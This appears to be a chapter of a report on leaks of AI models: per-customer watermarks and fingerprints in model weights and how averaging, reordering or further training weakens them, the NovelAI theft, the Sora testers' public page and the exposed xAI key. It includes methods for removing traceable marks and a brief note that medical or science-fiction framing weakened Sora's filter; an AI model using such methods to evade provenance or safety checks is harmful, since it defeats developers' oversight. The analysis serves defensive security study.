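Three bits have flipped, but the developer still reads 178. The vote fails only when at least two of the three bits in a group flip, which has a probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%. The chance of reading the whole code correctly rises to 94%. Writing each bit five times raises it to 99%.

More efficient codes can correct more flips with the same number of bits. Three-fold repetition over 24 bits is guaranteed to correct only one flip, because two flips might fall in the same group. The extended Golay code, a standard error-correcting code, also uses 24 bits but provides 4,096 codewords, any two of which differ in at least eight places, so a developer can correct any three flips. A developer with only ten customers can choose ten codewords that are even further apart, so that a badly damaged mark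 is more likely to match nobody than to match an innocent customer.

### How researchers mark language models

Researchers have proposed more sophisticated marks than the one above, partly to make them harder to find. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that stores the recipient's identity in the order of the weights. Developers can rearrange some of a model's internal units without affecting its output if they rearrange the connected weights to match. For each block of the model, one byte of the identity selects one of 256 orders. To read that byte, the developer tries all 256 and finds the one that best matches the leaked file. Most versions of the method can store 64 bytes (512 bits) in a model with seven billion parameters.

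A leaker can defeat a watermark based on the order of a model's units by rearranging them again, which also leaves the output unchanged. Guo, Zhu and colleagues criticise an earlier reordering method for this weakness in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025). Their own design, from the computer maker Lenovo, gives each user a secret key and alters 50 rows of the table that turns pieces of text into numbers. After these changes, certain calculations give a result close to zero with the right key but not with random ones. The calculations use combinations of weights that stay the same when someone reorders or rescales the model.

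*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites the miqu leak as a reason to give each customer's copy a different watermark. If every copy has the same watermark, the developer can use it to prove that a leaked model is its own, but not to identify which customer leaked it.

Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. Each customer's code has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols. Each position also has a secret phrase. When the developer puts that phrase at the start of a prompt, small changes elsewhere in the model steer the router towards one of four reserved experts, and the selected expert indicates the symbol. Without the phrase, the router behaves almost normally.

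The developer trains 4 × 16 = 64 sets of changes once, then adds the appropriate 16 to each customer's copy. This gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. On the two models Liu and colleagues timed, training took an hour or two and each new copy took 0.6 to 3.2 seconds to make. The researchers could read the code from the router's choices or from the weights. If the leaked model was running on someone else's server, they could usually work out the code from its replies alone.

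The marked copies kept about 97% of the original models' accuracy on average. In the worst case, one model's score on a reading test fell from 45.7% to 38.3%, a drop that a paying customer might well notice. This method would not have suited miqu, because miqu was based on Llama 2, which has no separate experts or router.

### Whether the marks survive

Quantisation is the change that matters most for a leak like miqu's, since people who share big models routinely shrink them this way. Watermarks hold up well against it. Guo and colleagues detected theirs every time after reducing three models to 8 or 4 bits, except that the detection rate fell to 84% for the smallest model, Gemma-2B, at 4 bits with the version of the watermark designed for many users.

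Liu and colleagues tested quantisation down to 2 bits. With two of the three methods they tried, they recovered every code from the weights, even though the 2-bit models were nearly useless. With the third, the codes mostly disappeared at 2 bits, but so did the model's ability to write sensible text. The smallest miqu file, at 2.9 bits per weight, was close to this limit, but the other two were well above it.

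Further training is a harder test because it is meant to change the weights. Guo and colleagues trained marked models on up to 100,000 examples, five times over. Most of the 50 marked rows still gave a strong signal, and they estimated a 99.96% chance of reading the mark correctly. With 100,000 users, they estimated a 0.007% chance that some innocent user's key would match. They calculated both figures by assuming that each row survives or fails independently, which may be too generous because the same training affects all the rows.

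Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the symbols after further training, but they trained for only 300 steps of two examples each. Someone adapting a model for a real product would often train it for far longer. They also deleted the quarter of the experts that the model used least. They could then read only 69 to 77% of the symbols correctly from the router's choices, although the weights still contained the full code.

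Many researchers work instead on fingerprints, usually a secret question and an unusual answer that the developer trains the model to give. The developer can check for a fingerprint by asking the question, without seeing the weights. A fingerprint normally identifies the developer, but it could identify a customer if each customer's copy had a different answer. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a system that takes a written request for a fingerprint and generates the changes needed to add it to a model, which would make it easier to produce a separate fingerprint for each copy.

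The results for fingerprints vary much more:

- *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two rounds of training on ordinary instructions completely erased an older fingerprint called Chain&Hash.
- *DNF* (2026) also found that this method, under the name HashChain, fell from working to 0% after further training, while a fingerprint made from rare words stayed at 100%.
- *EditMark* (2025), which writes its mark by editing particular facts or answers in the model, found it largely intact after one round of training.
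- *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect survival at 8 and 4 bits.

Merging causes more trouble, because hobbyists often combine two related models by averaging their weights, which dilutes any mark that only one of them carries. FPEdit's mark became weaker as the share of the unmarked model increased. KinGuard's stayed close to 100% in every mixture its developers tried, but they found that merging quickly erased a fingerprint called IF-SFT. In the DNF experiments, what appears to be a closely related fingerprint was "markedly more robust" to merging than others. The tests used different models and different merge partners, so neither result establishes how well such a fingerprint would survive in practice. The researchers also chose which attacks to try on their own designs, and somebody determined to remove a mark might choose more effective ones.

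Developers can sometimes recognise a model without having watermarked it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares how models process text internally, and reports similarity scores close to 1 between original models and versions that other people had trained further. This kind of comparison could help show that a suspicious model came from Mistral or Llama 2, but it could not have identified the customer who leaked miqu, because every customer's copy would have had the same traits.

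### When recipients compare copies

If two recipients' copies differ only in their marks, they can find parts of those marks by comparing the files, which neither could do alone. They can then change the weights that differ or average the two files.

*AquaLoRA* (2024) tested this on image generators by averaging two copies with different marks. Where both copies had the same bit, the bit almost always survived. Where they disagreed, the result was close to a coin toss. Applied to the eight-bit example, with 178 and 155 as the two customers:

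customer 178: 10110010
customer 155: 10011011
averaged copy: 10?1?01?

The three uncertain bits allow eight codes. Two belong to the guilty customers, and the other six belong to innocent ones if the developer has issued every code. In that case, if each uncertain bit comes out at random, the developer has a 75% chance of accusing an innocent customer. Error correction helps little because it is designed for random damage, and this damage occurs exactly where the guilty customers' codes differ.

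*Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing* (2024) points out that one person could pose as two participants and receive both copies. This would have been easier at Meta, which used an application form, than at Mistral, whose customers had to negotiate for access.

Guo and colleagues try to hide the marks by adding noise to the unmarked rows as well. With some settings, they could still trace groups of up to eight users who averaged their copies of Llama 3, but others gave worse results.

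Another defence uses Tardos codes, originally developed to trace pirated digital content. The developer marks each customer's copy with a code in which some symbols are rare at each position. If a leaked copy contains a rare symbol, suspicion falls on the few customers who received it. Over many positions, the evidence builds up against the guilty customers, while innocent ones match only by chance. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) applied the idea to AI models whose users averaged the weights of their copies. *BlackCATT* (2026), a study of models that several participants train together, confirmed that giving each participant a different mark was not enough to stop this kind of cheating.

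Liu and colleagues use such a code. When two customers average their copies, half of each customer's changes remain in the weights, which also lets the developer measure what fraction of the group had each symbol. With the standard 16-position code and 100 customers, they correctly identified every member of groups of up to 20. With 10,000 customers, they could do so only for groups of up to five. Larger codes did better. In the paper's best result, the method identified at least one member of a group of 100, but the test included only 100 customers, so any customer it named would have been a member.

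Short codes fail because there are more possible groups than distinguishable results. If five people hold copies and each position has four symbols, there are 56 ways to divide the five among the symbols. With eight positions and 10,000 customers:

possible groups of five = about 8.3 × 10^17
possible results = 56^8 = about 9.7 × 10^13

On average, thousands of different groups would share each result. Doubling the code to 16 positions raises the number of possible results to about 9.4 × 10^27, which is more than enough in principle. Liu and colleagues make no accusation when the evidence is ambiguous, which protects innocent customers but lets some guilty ones escape.

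### What a match can prove

A customer-specific watermark identifies only the organisation whose copy leaked, unless the developer or customer also marks each person's copy. Mensch knew that an employee was responsible, which he could not have learned from an ordinary customer watermark. The customer may have investigated and told Mistral, or the employee may have confessed. If Mistral had very few customers for this model, it could have telephoned all of them in the three days before Mensch spoke.

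Mensch said the copy was watermarked but didn't say what the mark encoded, and Mistral doesn't seem to have explained it since. The mark may have differed between customers, or it may have been the same in every copy and served only to prove that the model was Mistral's. Outsiders can't easily check, because a well-designed mark can't be read without the developer's secret key.

Even a perfect watermark match shows only whose copy leaked. A hacker might have stolen it from the customer, or a departing contractor might have taken it. The developer could also have leaked it, since it can make another file with the same mark. In a lawsuit, the developer would need other evidence, such as the customer's download records.

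A watermark also can't identify the source of a leak until the developer finds a leaked copy, and it can discourage leaks only if recipients know about it. It is not clear whether Mistral had warned its customers, and the employee who uploaded miqu either did not know about the watermark or did not expect it to matter. Telling customers that each copy is traceable might make them more careful about which employees can access the file, but it also gives a deliberate leaker a reason to try to remove the watermark first.

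## Weights stolen from a company's repositories: NovelAI in 2022

NovelAI opened its image generator to paying customers on 3 October 2022, and three days later it was dealing with the theft of its source code and models. Customers could use the generator only as a hosted service, and the company had not offered the weights to anyone outside. The leaks of LLaMA and miqu, by contrast, began with people who had permission to hold a copy.

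### What NovelAI sold

Anlatan, a company based in Delaware, launched NovelAI in June 2021 as a subscription service that helps people write stories. The company added the image generator to illustrate those stories, mostly in the style of Japanese animation. According to Wikipedia's *NovelAI*, Anlatan trained the model on pictures from Danbooru, a website where users repost other people's illustrations with detailed tags. Danbooru's operators said they had nothing to do with this and did not condone it.

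Anlatan built on Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI had published in August. Training them had taken 150,000 hours of chip time at about $4 an hour, or roughly $600,000, according to figures that Stability AI's founder gave in a public session that October, transcribed in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. Anlatan's developers were among the outsiders who had access to the model for research before its release, according to NovelAI's technical post *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion*.

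The post explains how they improved on it. Stable Diffusion had learned from square pictures. Developers usually make a tall picture square by keeping only its centre, which removes a third of one that measures 512 by 768 pixels. A model trained this way often draws people without heads or feet. Cropping also makes the labels wrong, since a picture with the tag "crown" may no longer contain a crown. NovelAI sorted its training pictures into groups of similar shape, so that each batch contained pictures of a single size. No side could be longer than 1,024 pixels, and the total area had a limit:

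512 × 768 = 393,216 pixels

A group 384 pixels wide could therefore be 1,024 pixels tall, which gives the same area. Most pictures then lost fewer than 32 pixels to cropping.

NovelAI also raised the maximum prompt length from 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 225. Its software splits a long prompt into blocks of 75 tokens, converts each block into numbers separately and joins the results. The conversion is done by the model's text encoder, which has a series of layers. Stable Diffusion used the output of the last layer, but NovelAI switched to the second-to-last because the model then learned more quickly to keep one detail from affecting another. In early trials, the prompt "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress" tended to turn the character's hair and eyes red as well.

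Another addition, the hypernetwork, later caused an argument. While Stable Diffusion makes a picture, it repeatedly compares the unfinished image with the description to determine which words should affect which areas. A hypernetwork is a small extra network that changes the numbers representing the words during these comparisons and leaves the rest of the model alone. NovelAI used hypernetworks to teach the model a particular subject or style, and found that they worked especially well with few examples, when retraining the whole model would have made it worse at other things.

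### What the intruder took

NovelAI announced the breach on Twitter. The Japanese news site Gigazine, which Wikipedia quotes, dated the announcement to 6 October and reported that someone had hacked Anlatan's GitHub repository and that NovelAI's source code had leaked. Another Japanese site, ASCII.jp, dated the leak to 8 October. The break-in can't have come after the announcement, so the later date may be when the files became easy to find, or a mistake.

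The stolen material included models as well as code. ASCII.jp concluded that the code was probably genuine, and Anlatan largely confirmed this in a copyright complaint in November 2022, which GitHub (2022) published. Anlatan accused a user of distributing "our model and development code". The code included part of the system that ran NovelAI's service, and Anlatan said the original was in a private repository that the user had no permission to open.

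A repository holds a project's files and a record of changes to them. The owner of a private GitHub repository decides which accounts can open it, but the files are stored on GitHub's servers. The intruder therefore took at least some of the material from another company's service. Gigazine's account concerns only Anlatan's repository, so it is not evidence that GitHub's own security failed.

It is less clear where Anlatan kept the weights. Mostaque described Stable Diffusion as a two-gigabyte file, and GitHub normally refuses files over 100 megabytes, although it offers separate storage for larger ones. According to the title of stopleakedmodel's Hugging Face post, *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出* (2023), the trained models leaked through unauthorised access to NovelAI's GitHub "and secondary repositories". That would explain how an intruder got such large files, but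 an anonymous post from seven months later is weak evidence. It is not publicly known what the secondary repositories were, or whether Anlatan or another company ran them.

ASCII.jp reported in December 2022 that Anlatan had not disclosed how the intruder got in, and no later explanation appears to be public. The intruder's identity and how long they had access are also unknown.

Accounts of the breach describe stolen code and models but do not mention customer records. Anlatan said around the same time that it did not store customers' generated pictures on its servers. Neither the accounts nor this statement establishes whether anyone saw customers' names, email addresses or payment details.

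### How the files spread

Many people already wanted to use the model. A surge of visitors, largely from Japan and South Korea, and the hacking together forced NovelAI to pause its service for emergency maintenance, according to Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan’s anime community* (2022). The model's accuracy in imitating anime attracted users, and Virginia Hilton, NovelAI's community manager, thought it also had to do with the outrage among artists. By 13 October users had posted 2,111 pictures with NovelAI's tag on Pixiv, a Japanese site for sharing art, but the tag doesn't distinguish subscribers' pictures from those made with the stolen copy.

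The stolen copy could make similar pictures without a subscription. In its complaint to GitHub, Anlatan listed a repository of download links, along with 23 copies made by other users. The repository's name included "4chan", which suggests that the files had circulated on the message board where LLaMA and Stable Diffusion also appeared. Anlatan also complained to Google about shared notebooks that let people run programs on Google's computers. According to *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, a Hugging Face post that reproduces the notices, the notebooks were distributing "leaked checkpoint" files, which are saved sets of weights.

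Volunteers quickly worked out how to get good results. The news page of an unofficial Chinese guide, novelai.dev's *新闻*, tracked their progress almost daily. On 10 October it reported that a popular free program for running Stable Diffusion models could now start on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory. The next day the program gained a setting that adjusts the seed, a number that determines the random noise from which an image generator starts. Users who entered 31337 in this setting got results similar to those of the official service.

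By 19 October links to various models were failing, and the guide included a request for readers with spare capacity to help with backup links. Four days later it included a report that a Chinese company, apparently Baidu, was blocking NovelAI's model. These blocks must have made the files harder to find, but Anlatan was still asking GitHub to remove copies at the end of November.

### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111's program

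The free program was Stable Diffusion WebUI, which let people adjust a model's settings without knowing how to code. Its main developer went by AUTOMATIC1111, or AUTOMATIC. After the theft, AUTOMATIC added support for hypernetworks, which allowed the program to work with the leaked files.

According to novelai.dev, moderators of the Stable Diffusion community on Discord, a chat service, asked AUTOMATIC to remove the feature. They said a core NovelAI developer was sure the code was connected to the stolen source. AUTOMATIC refused, saying the code was original and hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. He said the disputed function came from open-source work published on 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI had used his code. He was then banned from the community.

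Mostaque took responsibility for the ban. In the October session he praised the program for making Stable Diffusion accessible to more people, but said Stability AI had a strict policy against supporting stolen code. He was worried about safety and about legal liability for community members. He said the company had no commercial partnership with NovelAI, although the two had collaborated.

Mostaque also answered the charge that NovelAI had copied code. He said NovelAI had admitted copying some code covered by the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone who runs a modified program as an online service to share its source with users. According to him, NovelAI withdrew the code as soon as it learned of the problem and apologised, while AUTOMATIC had done neither. But he also said that AUTOMATIC's program was not open source, which seems to conflict with an AGPL licence if both remarks concerned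 the same code. Users were still raising questions about the program's licence in November.

AUTOMATIC clearly made the leaked model easier to use, but he could have done that without copying any of NovelAI's code. The December 2021 date is a good defence for the function he pointed to, because NovelAI's work on Stable Diffusion came later. It is little help in judging the rest of what he added. Mostaque relied partly on messages that were not public, and he did not present a comparison of the two sets of code. Outsiders could hardly make one without looking at the stolen files.

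NovelAI published a technical post within days of the theft, and anyone who read it could then build hypernetworks from the description. Mostaque believed that NovelAI had been about to open-source its improvements the following week anyway. He does not seem to have meant the weights, which let people make NovelAI's pictures without paying for the service or training a model themselves.

The ban had little effect on the program. Reddit's Stable Diffusion forum dropped the program from its pinned guide on 13 October, but Stability AI did not try to remove it from GitHub, and AUTOMATIC kept updating it. Mostaque said he was willing to hear an appeal but had not received one.

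### Why limits on early access would not have helped

There is no sign that a researcher, customer or tester passed on NovelAI's model. The company, Anlatan, was not handing out the weights, so a stricter application form, a shorter list of recipients or a separate watermark for each customer would not have helped. Anlatan needed better protection for its own repositories, but outsiders don't know how the intruder got in, so they can't say which protection was missing.

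This depends on the company's description of the event as a hack. The public evidence is too thin to rule out that an employee or collaborator with access to the repositories took the files. Even then, the problem would have been the access given to people building the model, which a programme for outside testers does not control.

Mostaque said in the same session that Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked when Stability AI released them to academics, which strengthens the thin evidence for the August leak. NovelAI had research access to that model, though nothing suggests that it was the source. Stability AI could have reduced the risk in August by giving the weights to fewer people. Anlatan had already restricted its own model further by offering only hosted access, but the weights were still stolen.

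In the leaks of LLaMA, Stable Diffusion and miqu, full copies of the weights were on machines that the developer did not run. Anlatan similarly kept at least its code on GitHub, and perhaps its weights on another outside service. Using these services is normal and may well be safer than running one's own, but anyone who gains control of an approved account can download everything that account can access.

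Many people also had suitable graphics cards and a free program that its developer updated almost daily, so they could use the stolen files within days. Some had little sympathy for Anlatan because of where its training pictures came from. When someone posted the company's copyright notices on Hugging Face, one person replied by asking whether NovelAI's own use of artists' work wasn't also piracy.

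## Shared and exposed access keys: Sora in 2024 and xAI in 2025

An access key to a hosted model works for anyone who has it. In November 2024 a group of artists used their early access to open Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, to the public for about three hours. In spring 2025, a key that an xAI employee had left in public code turned out to work on dozens of private models. In both cases, the keys let strangers use the models but not download them.

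### The artists testing Sora

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024, then invited artists, designers and filmmakers to try it. More than 300 people in over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). That averages about 1,700 per person, or six a day. Some testers had access for much longer than others. The filmmakers Will Selviz and Manuel Sainsily, who discussed their work in OpenAI's *Sora Alpha Artists* (2025), were among the first ten testers.

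The artists paid nothing. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator appears to have leaked*, a spokesperson said their only obligations were to use Sora "responsibly" and not share confidential details. The spokesperson did not explain which uses were responsible or which details were confidential. At least one tester, the musician André Allen Anjos, had a non-disclosure agreement that limited what he could say in public.

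OpenAI also used the artists' work to promote Sora. Its March web page, *Sora* (2024), presented videos by early users along with their praise. The director Paul Trillo said it was the first time he had felt "unchained as a filmmaker". Another video came from a group that included Patrick Cederberg. TechCrunch later noted that he had to generate hundreds of clips before he got one he could use.

### How the public page worked

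On 26 November 2024, a group calling itself "Sora PR Puppets" published a page on Hugging Face where anyone could type a short description and get a video. The clips could last ten seconds and have a resolution of up to 1080p. The page was one of the small programs that Hugging Face hosts alongside models.

Tibor Blaho, a developer who read the program's code, found that it sent requests to OpenAI with fixed "headers and cookies" from the page's settings on Hugging Face. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s Sora appears to have leaked* (2024) reproduced his post. A header is extra information that travels with a request, and a cookie is a short piece of text that lets a website recognise someone who has already logged in. The page therefore worked roughly like this:

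1. A visitor typed a description of a video.
2. The program, running on Hugging Face's computers, attached the testers' credentials and sent the request to OpenAI.
3. OpenAI's server accepted the credentials and made the video on OpenAI's own hardware.
4. The program downloaded the video and showed it to the visitor.

The credentials were real, so OpenAI's server could not tell from them that a stranger had written the description.

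Some reports made the leak sound bigger than this. Artnet News wrote that the artists had leaked Sora's code, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* described them as sharing their access keys. If the credentials were in the page's private settings, as Blaho's reading suggests, visitors could use them through the page but could not copy them. Publishing the credentials themselves would have been harder to contain, because other people could have set up their own pages and run them until OpenAI cancelled the credentials.

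### Three hours of public access

A TechCrunch reporter who tried the page found a long queue. The page had stopped working by 12:01 p.m. New York time. The artists said it had lasted three hours, so it probably opened at about nine that morning.

Visitors made 217 videos in that time, according to Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*. Jake Elwes, an artist, had helped organise the protest. If every clip ran for ten seconds, that was about 36 minutes of footage. It was also about 72 videos an hour, which is close to the average rate at which all 300 testers together had been sending requests:

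500,000 requests ÷ 274 days ÷ 24 hours = about 76 an hour

OpenAI then stopped everyone in the artist programme from using Sora. A spokesperson confirmed to Goldman (2024, *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*) that the company had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this". Only about 20 artists had taken part in the protest, according to a Washington Post report relayed by Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*. Roughly 280 others who had not taken part therefore also lost access.

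OpenAI did not explain why it paused the whole programme. Cancelling one tester's credentials might not have been enough, because another member of the group could have supplied new ones. Some of the protesters were also anonymous at first, and OpenAI may not have known that morning how many testers supported them.

The protesters expected to lose their access. Elwes wrote that they had decided to "burn their tokens" and give up any future part in OpenAI's programmes. They may also have faced legal trouble if they had signed the same kind of agreement as Anjos. The group declined to answer when Artnet News asked whether they were worried about repercussions.

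### The open letter and OpenAI's reply

The page carried an open letter, *DEAR CORPORATE AI OVERLORDS*, by Elwes, Akten and colleagues. They wrote that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their films screened, but the artists considered this little compensation for the publicity OpenAI would receive. They also complained that OpenAI had to approve every video before anyone could share it.

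Elwes and colleagues accused the company of "art washing", by which they meant using artists to persuade the world that Sora was good for art. They did not object to AI itself, and recommended video generators that artists could download and run themselves, such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1. They admitted that many artists lacked the hardware or skills to run them.

Two weeks later Elwes also asked why artists should treat OpenAI's intellectual property as off limits if OpenAI did not treat theirs that way. Many artists suspected that OpenAI had trained Sora on their work without permission. In March the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had said she wasn't sure whether the training data included YouTube videos.

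OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or use Sora. It said hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first, and that it would keep supporting them with grants and events. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) described the reply as a rejection of the group's accusations.

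This reply dealt with whether OpenAI had forced anyone to work, but the artists' complaint was mostly about pay. OpenAI's own account supports them on one point, that their participation provided useful product research. In the system card, published two weeks after the protest, the company said artists had explained that the visible watermark got in the way of their work, so it decided to let paying users download videos without it. OpenAI also used requests from the artists' trial to test its filters. In return, the artists got free use of a tool for which OpenAI soon charged up to $200 a month.

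### What other artists in the programme said

Anjos, who records music as RAC, told The Washington Post that the protesters did not represent most of the testers. Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”* (2024) quotes him saying most were "excited about being involved".

Another tester defended the terms at greater length in *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), published in the Italian design magazine Domus. He called them "more than fair" because he had free access, did not have to report bugs or promote the company, and had entered the competition by choice. He agreed that prizes of around $1,500 were low, but he valued the publicity and the chance to travel at OpenAI's expense. He also pointed out that the protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and withdrew only shortly before the public release.

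He agreed with much of the letter, including its support for open-source models, but said he couldn't afford to follow its advice. Running such models at a professional standard takes powerful hardware, while a month or two of Sora would cost $200 to $400.

His account conflicts with the letter on who controlled the videos. Elwes and colleagues said OpenAI approved everything before artists shared it, whereas the Domus writer said he could publish what he liked as long as he respected intellectual property rights. The rules may have changed during the nine months or differed between testers. Or OpenAI's approval may have been mainly a copyright check, which one artist might find trivial and another insulting. The agreement does not seem to be public.

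It is hard to tell how common either view was. The critics were about one tester in 15, but others may have kept quiet because of their confidentiality agreements or to keep their access. Those who praised the programme often had reason to be grateful to OpenAI. For example, the company had screened Selviz and Sainsily's film at a New York cinema, and they were speaking at an OpenAI event.

### What got out of OpenAI

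The page gave people videos made on OpenAI's servers, and Sora's weights never left those servers. The Hugging Face profile of *PR Puppets*, the account that published the page, lists one program and no models or datasets. Goldman judged the leak "much less devastating" than a leak of the weights would have been. Unlike the leaked copies of LLaMA, the page became useless once OpenAI stopped accepting the credentials.

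OpenAI could not recall the videos, though. Slashpage's *Leaked Sora Gallery* collected 87 of them with the prompts that produced them. Such a collection lets competitors and customers judge a model, including its mistakes, before its developer is ready, but it is far too small to train a rival video generator. Most of the posted samples carried OpenAI's visible watermark, so viewers could tell where they came from.

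The program's code revealed a few details of the unreleased version, with references to a faster "turbo" variant, preset visual styles and a mode called "simple compose", The Decoder reported. Speed mattered because the version OpenAI had shown in February reportedly needed more than ten minutes to make a one-minute clip. But the code contained nothing about Sora's design or training videos, according to India TV (2024), relaying a Mashable report, so people who hoped to learn whether OpenAI had used YouTube could not find out from it.

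The public page also created some risk of misuse, because OpenAI had not finished testing Sora's safeguards. Its safety testers worked from September into December and found, for example, that medical or science-fiction settings could weaken the filter on sexual content until OpenAI added more protections. A visitor to the page might have found similar gaps, though there don't seem to be any reports that anyone did.

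OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, 13 days after the protest. OpenAI confirmed in *Sora is here* (2024) that this was a faster version called Sora Turbo, so the main fact in the leaked code had come out only two weeks early. The ordinary subscription allowed up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. People in Britain, Switzerland and most of Europe could not use Sora at first, so for some of them the protest page had been the only chance to try it that year. OpenAI withdrew the product in April 2026.

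### The key in an xAI employee's code

On 1 May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that a member of xAI's technical staff had exposed one of the company's access keys on GitHub. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), for the previous two months anyone who found the key could have sent requests to xAI's models as that employee.

The key worked on the public versions of xAI's chatbot, Grok, and on at least 60 private models. The private models included an unreleased one called grok-2.5V, a research version, and two whose names suggest internal uses, "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys and passwords, thought xAI had trained some of the models further on data from Musk's other companies, SpaceX and Tesla.

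Wiz's *xAI leaked API key* (2025), an entry in a security company's database of incidents, credits Philippe Caturegli with discovering the key. Caturegli, who works for the security consultancy Seralys, was the first to publicise it, in a post on LinkedIn. But GitGuardian's automatic scanner had found it earlier, and the company had already sent a warning that nobody acted on:

- On 2 March GitGuardian alerted the employee.
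- On 30 April, after Caturegli's post, it found that the key still worked and alerted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to submit a report through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws.
- A few hours later the repository containing the key disappeared from GitHub.

The key therefore worked for at least 59 days after the first warning. The exact cancellation date is not public, and xAI did not answer Krebs's questions. Removing the repository would not have been enough, because anyone who had copied the key could have kept using it until xAI cancelled it.

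It is also unclear how the key got into the repository, since the employee never explained. Programmers often keep keys in a settings file next to their code, and readers who commented on the article suggested that the employee uploaded the whole folder by mistake, including that file. This seems likely.

GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, warned that an attacker could use access like this to alter a model or plant malicious code. The published evidence does not go that far. GitGuardian established that someone with the key could send requests to the models, and a request does not change a model's weights. Caturegli had the more modest and more plausible concern that a model xAI had trained on internal documents might repeat some of their contents, so a stranger could learn about unfinished projects by asking the right questions. He saw no sign that the key gave access to government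 or user data.

Nobody has shown that a stranger misused the xAI key, but that doesn't mean nobody did. xAI could check its records for unusual requests, but outsiders can't see those records. In two months, someone could have collected a very large number of answers and used them to train an imitation of a private model. This wasn't possible with Sora, because the page had a queue and was available only briefly.

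Unlike the Sora testers, the person who exposed this key worked for the developer, so stricter vetting of outsiders would not have helped. But an early-access partner who writes software with a key can make the same mistake. Partners can also lose control of access in other ways, as when outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor's systems in 2026.

### Why one lasted hours and the other months

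The Sora protesters needed attention, so they published their page on a popular site with a letter to OpenAI. The company learned about the leak from them, at almost the same time as everyone else. The xAI employee presumably did not know the key was public, at least until the March alert, and anyone who found it and wanted to use it had good reason to keep quiet.

As a result, the xAI key worked nearly 500 times as long as the Sora page. More people may well have used the Sora leak, since crowds visited the page, while possibly no one but GitGuardian and Caturegli ever tried the key. But one spy or competitor with two months of unnoticed access to 60 private models could have learned more than all the visitors who made Sora videos that morning.

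GitGuardian had found the key by 2 March, so the delay at xAI was not mainly a failure of detection. The automatic alert went only to the employee, who may have missed it or not understood it. The security team would probably have acted sooner, since the repository came down quickly once GitGuardian contacted them.

### What limits, expiry dates and binding would have changed

A usage limit caps how many requests a key can make. The Sora testers had no such limit, according to their letter, and in three hours the public page made as many videos as an average tester would have requested in about five weeks. If OpenAI had limited each tester to 50 videos a day, a page using one tester's account would have reached the limit in about 40 minutes, but one using 20 artists' accounts could have made 1,000 videos, so the limit would not have mattered. A low limit would also have annoyed honest testers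 like Cederberg, who needed hundreds of attempts to get one good clip.

A cap on requests would have done little to limit access through the xAI key, because someone could have asked each of the 60 models a few questions without making more requests than a busy programmer does. Limiting the key to the models the employee needed would have helped more, because it would have kept the others out of reach.

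Expiry dates, by contrast, would have helped in the xAI case but done little to prevent the Sora leak. A one-day key would still have outlasted the three-hour protest, and a tester who wants to leak access can request a new key. But a forgotten key that has an expiry date stops working even if nobody notices it. If xAI's keys had lasted 30 days, the exposed one would have expired by 1 April at the latest, because it already existed on 2 March. Seven-day keys would have cut the exposure after the first warning from at least 59 days to at most seven. However, the employee would have had to replace the key every week, and might have been tempted to put each new one in the same file.

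A server can bind a key to a network by accepting it only from approved internet addresses. This might have made the xAI key useless to strangers, since the company could have required all requests to come through its own network, even when staff worked from home. It would also have blocked the Sora page, which sent its requests from Hugging Face's computers. The protesters could have got around this by routing the requests through a computer in one of their studios, though that takes more skill. OpenAI would also have struggled to keep a list of approved addresses for 300 artists in 60 countries, many of whom travelled or worked from home.

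A developer can also bind a key to a person, for example by requiring the user's own phone or security device to approve each session. A stranger who copied the xAI key from GitHub could not then have approved a session. The Sora artists could have, since they wanted to let people in, but OpenAI would still have known whose account was behind the page. It could have suspended that artist first, and the rest of the group if they supplied replacement access, while the other 280 testers kept working.

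## Access through a contractor's systems: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find ways to break into computers, on 7 April 2026 and said that only a limited set of organisations could use it. Outsiders in a private chat group reportedly began using it the same day. Like the people who made videos through the Sora testers' page, they sent requests to a hosted model, and there is no sign that they got its weights.

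### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model to date. It is a general-purpose language model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at coding and reasoning. It can read a program, find a flaw and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash or take over a machine.

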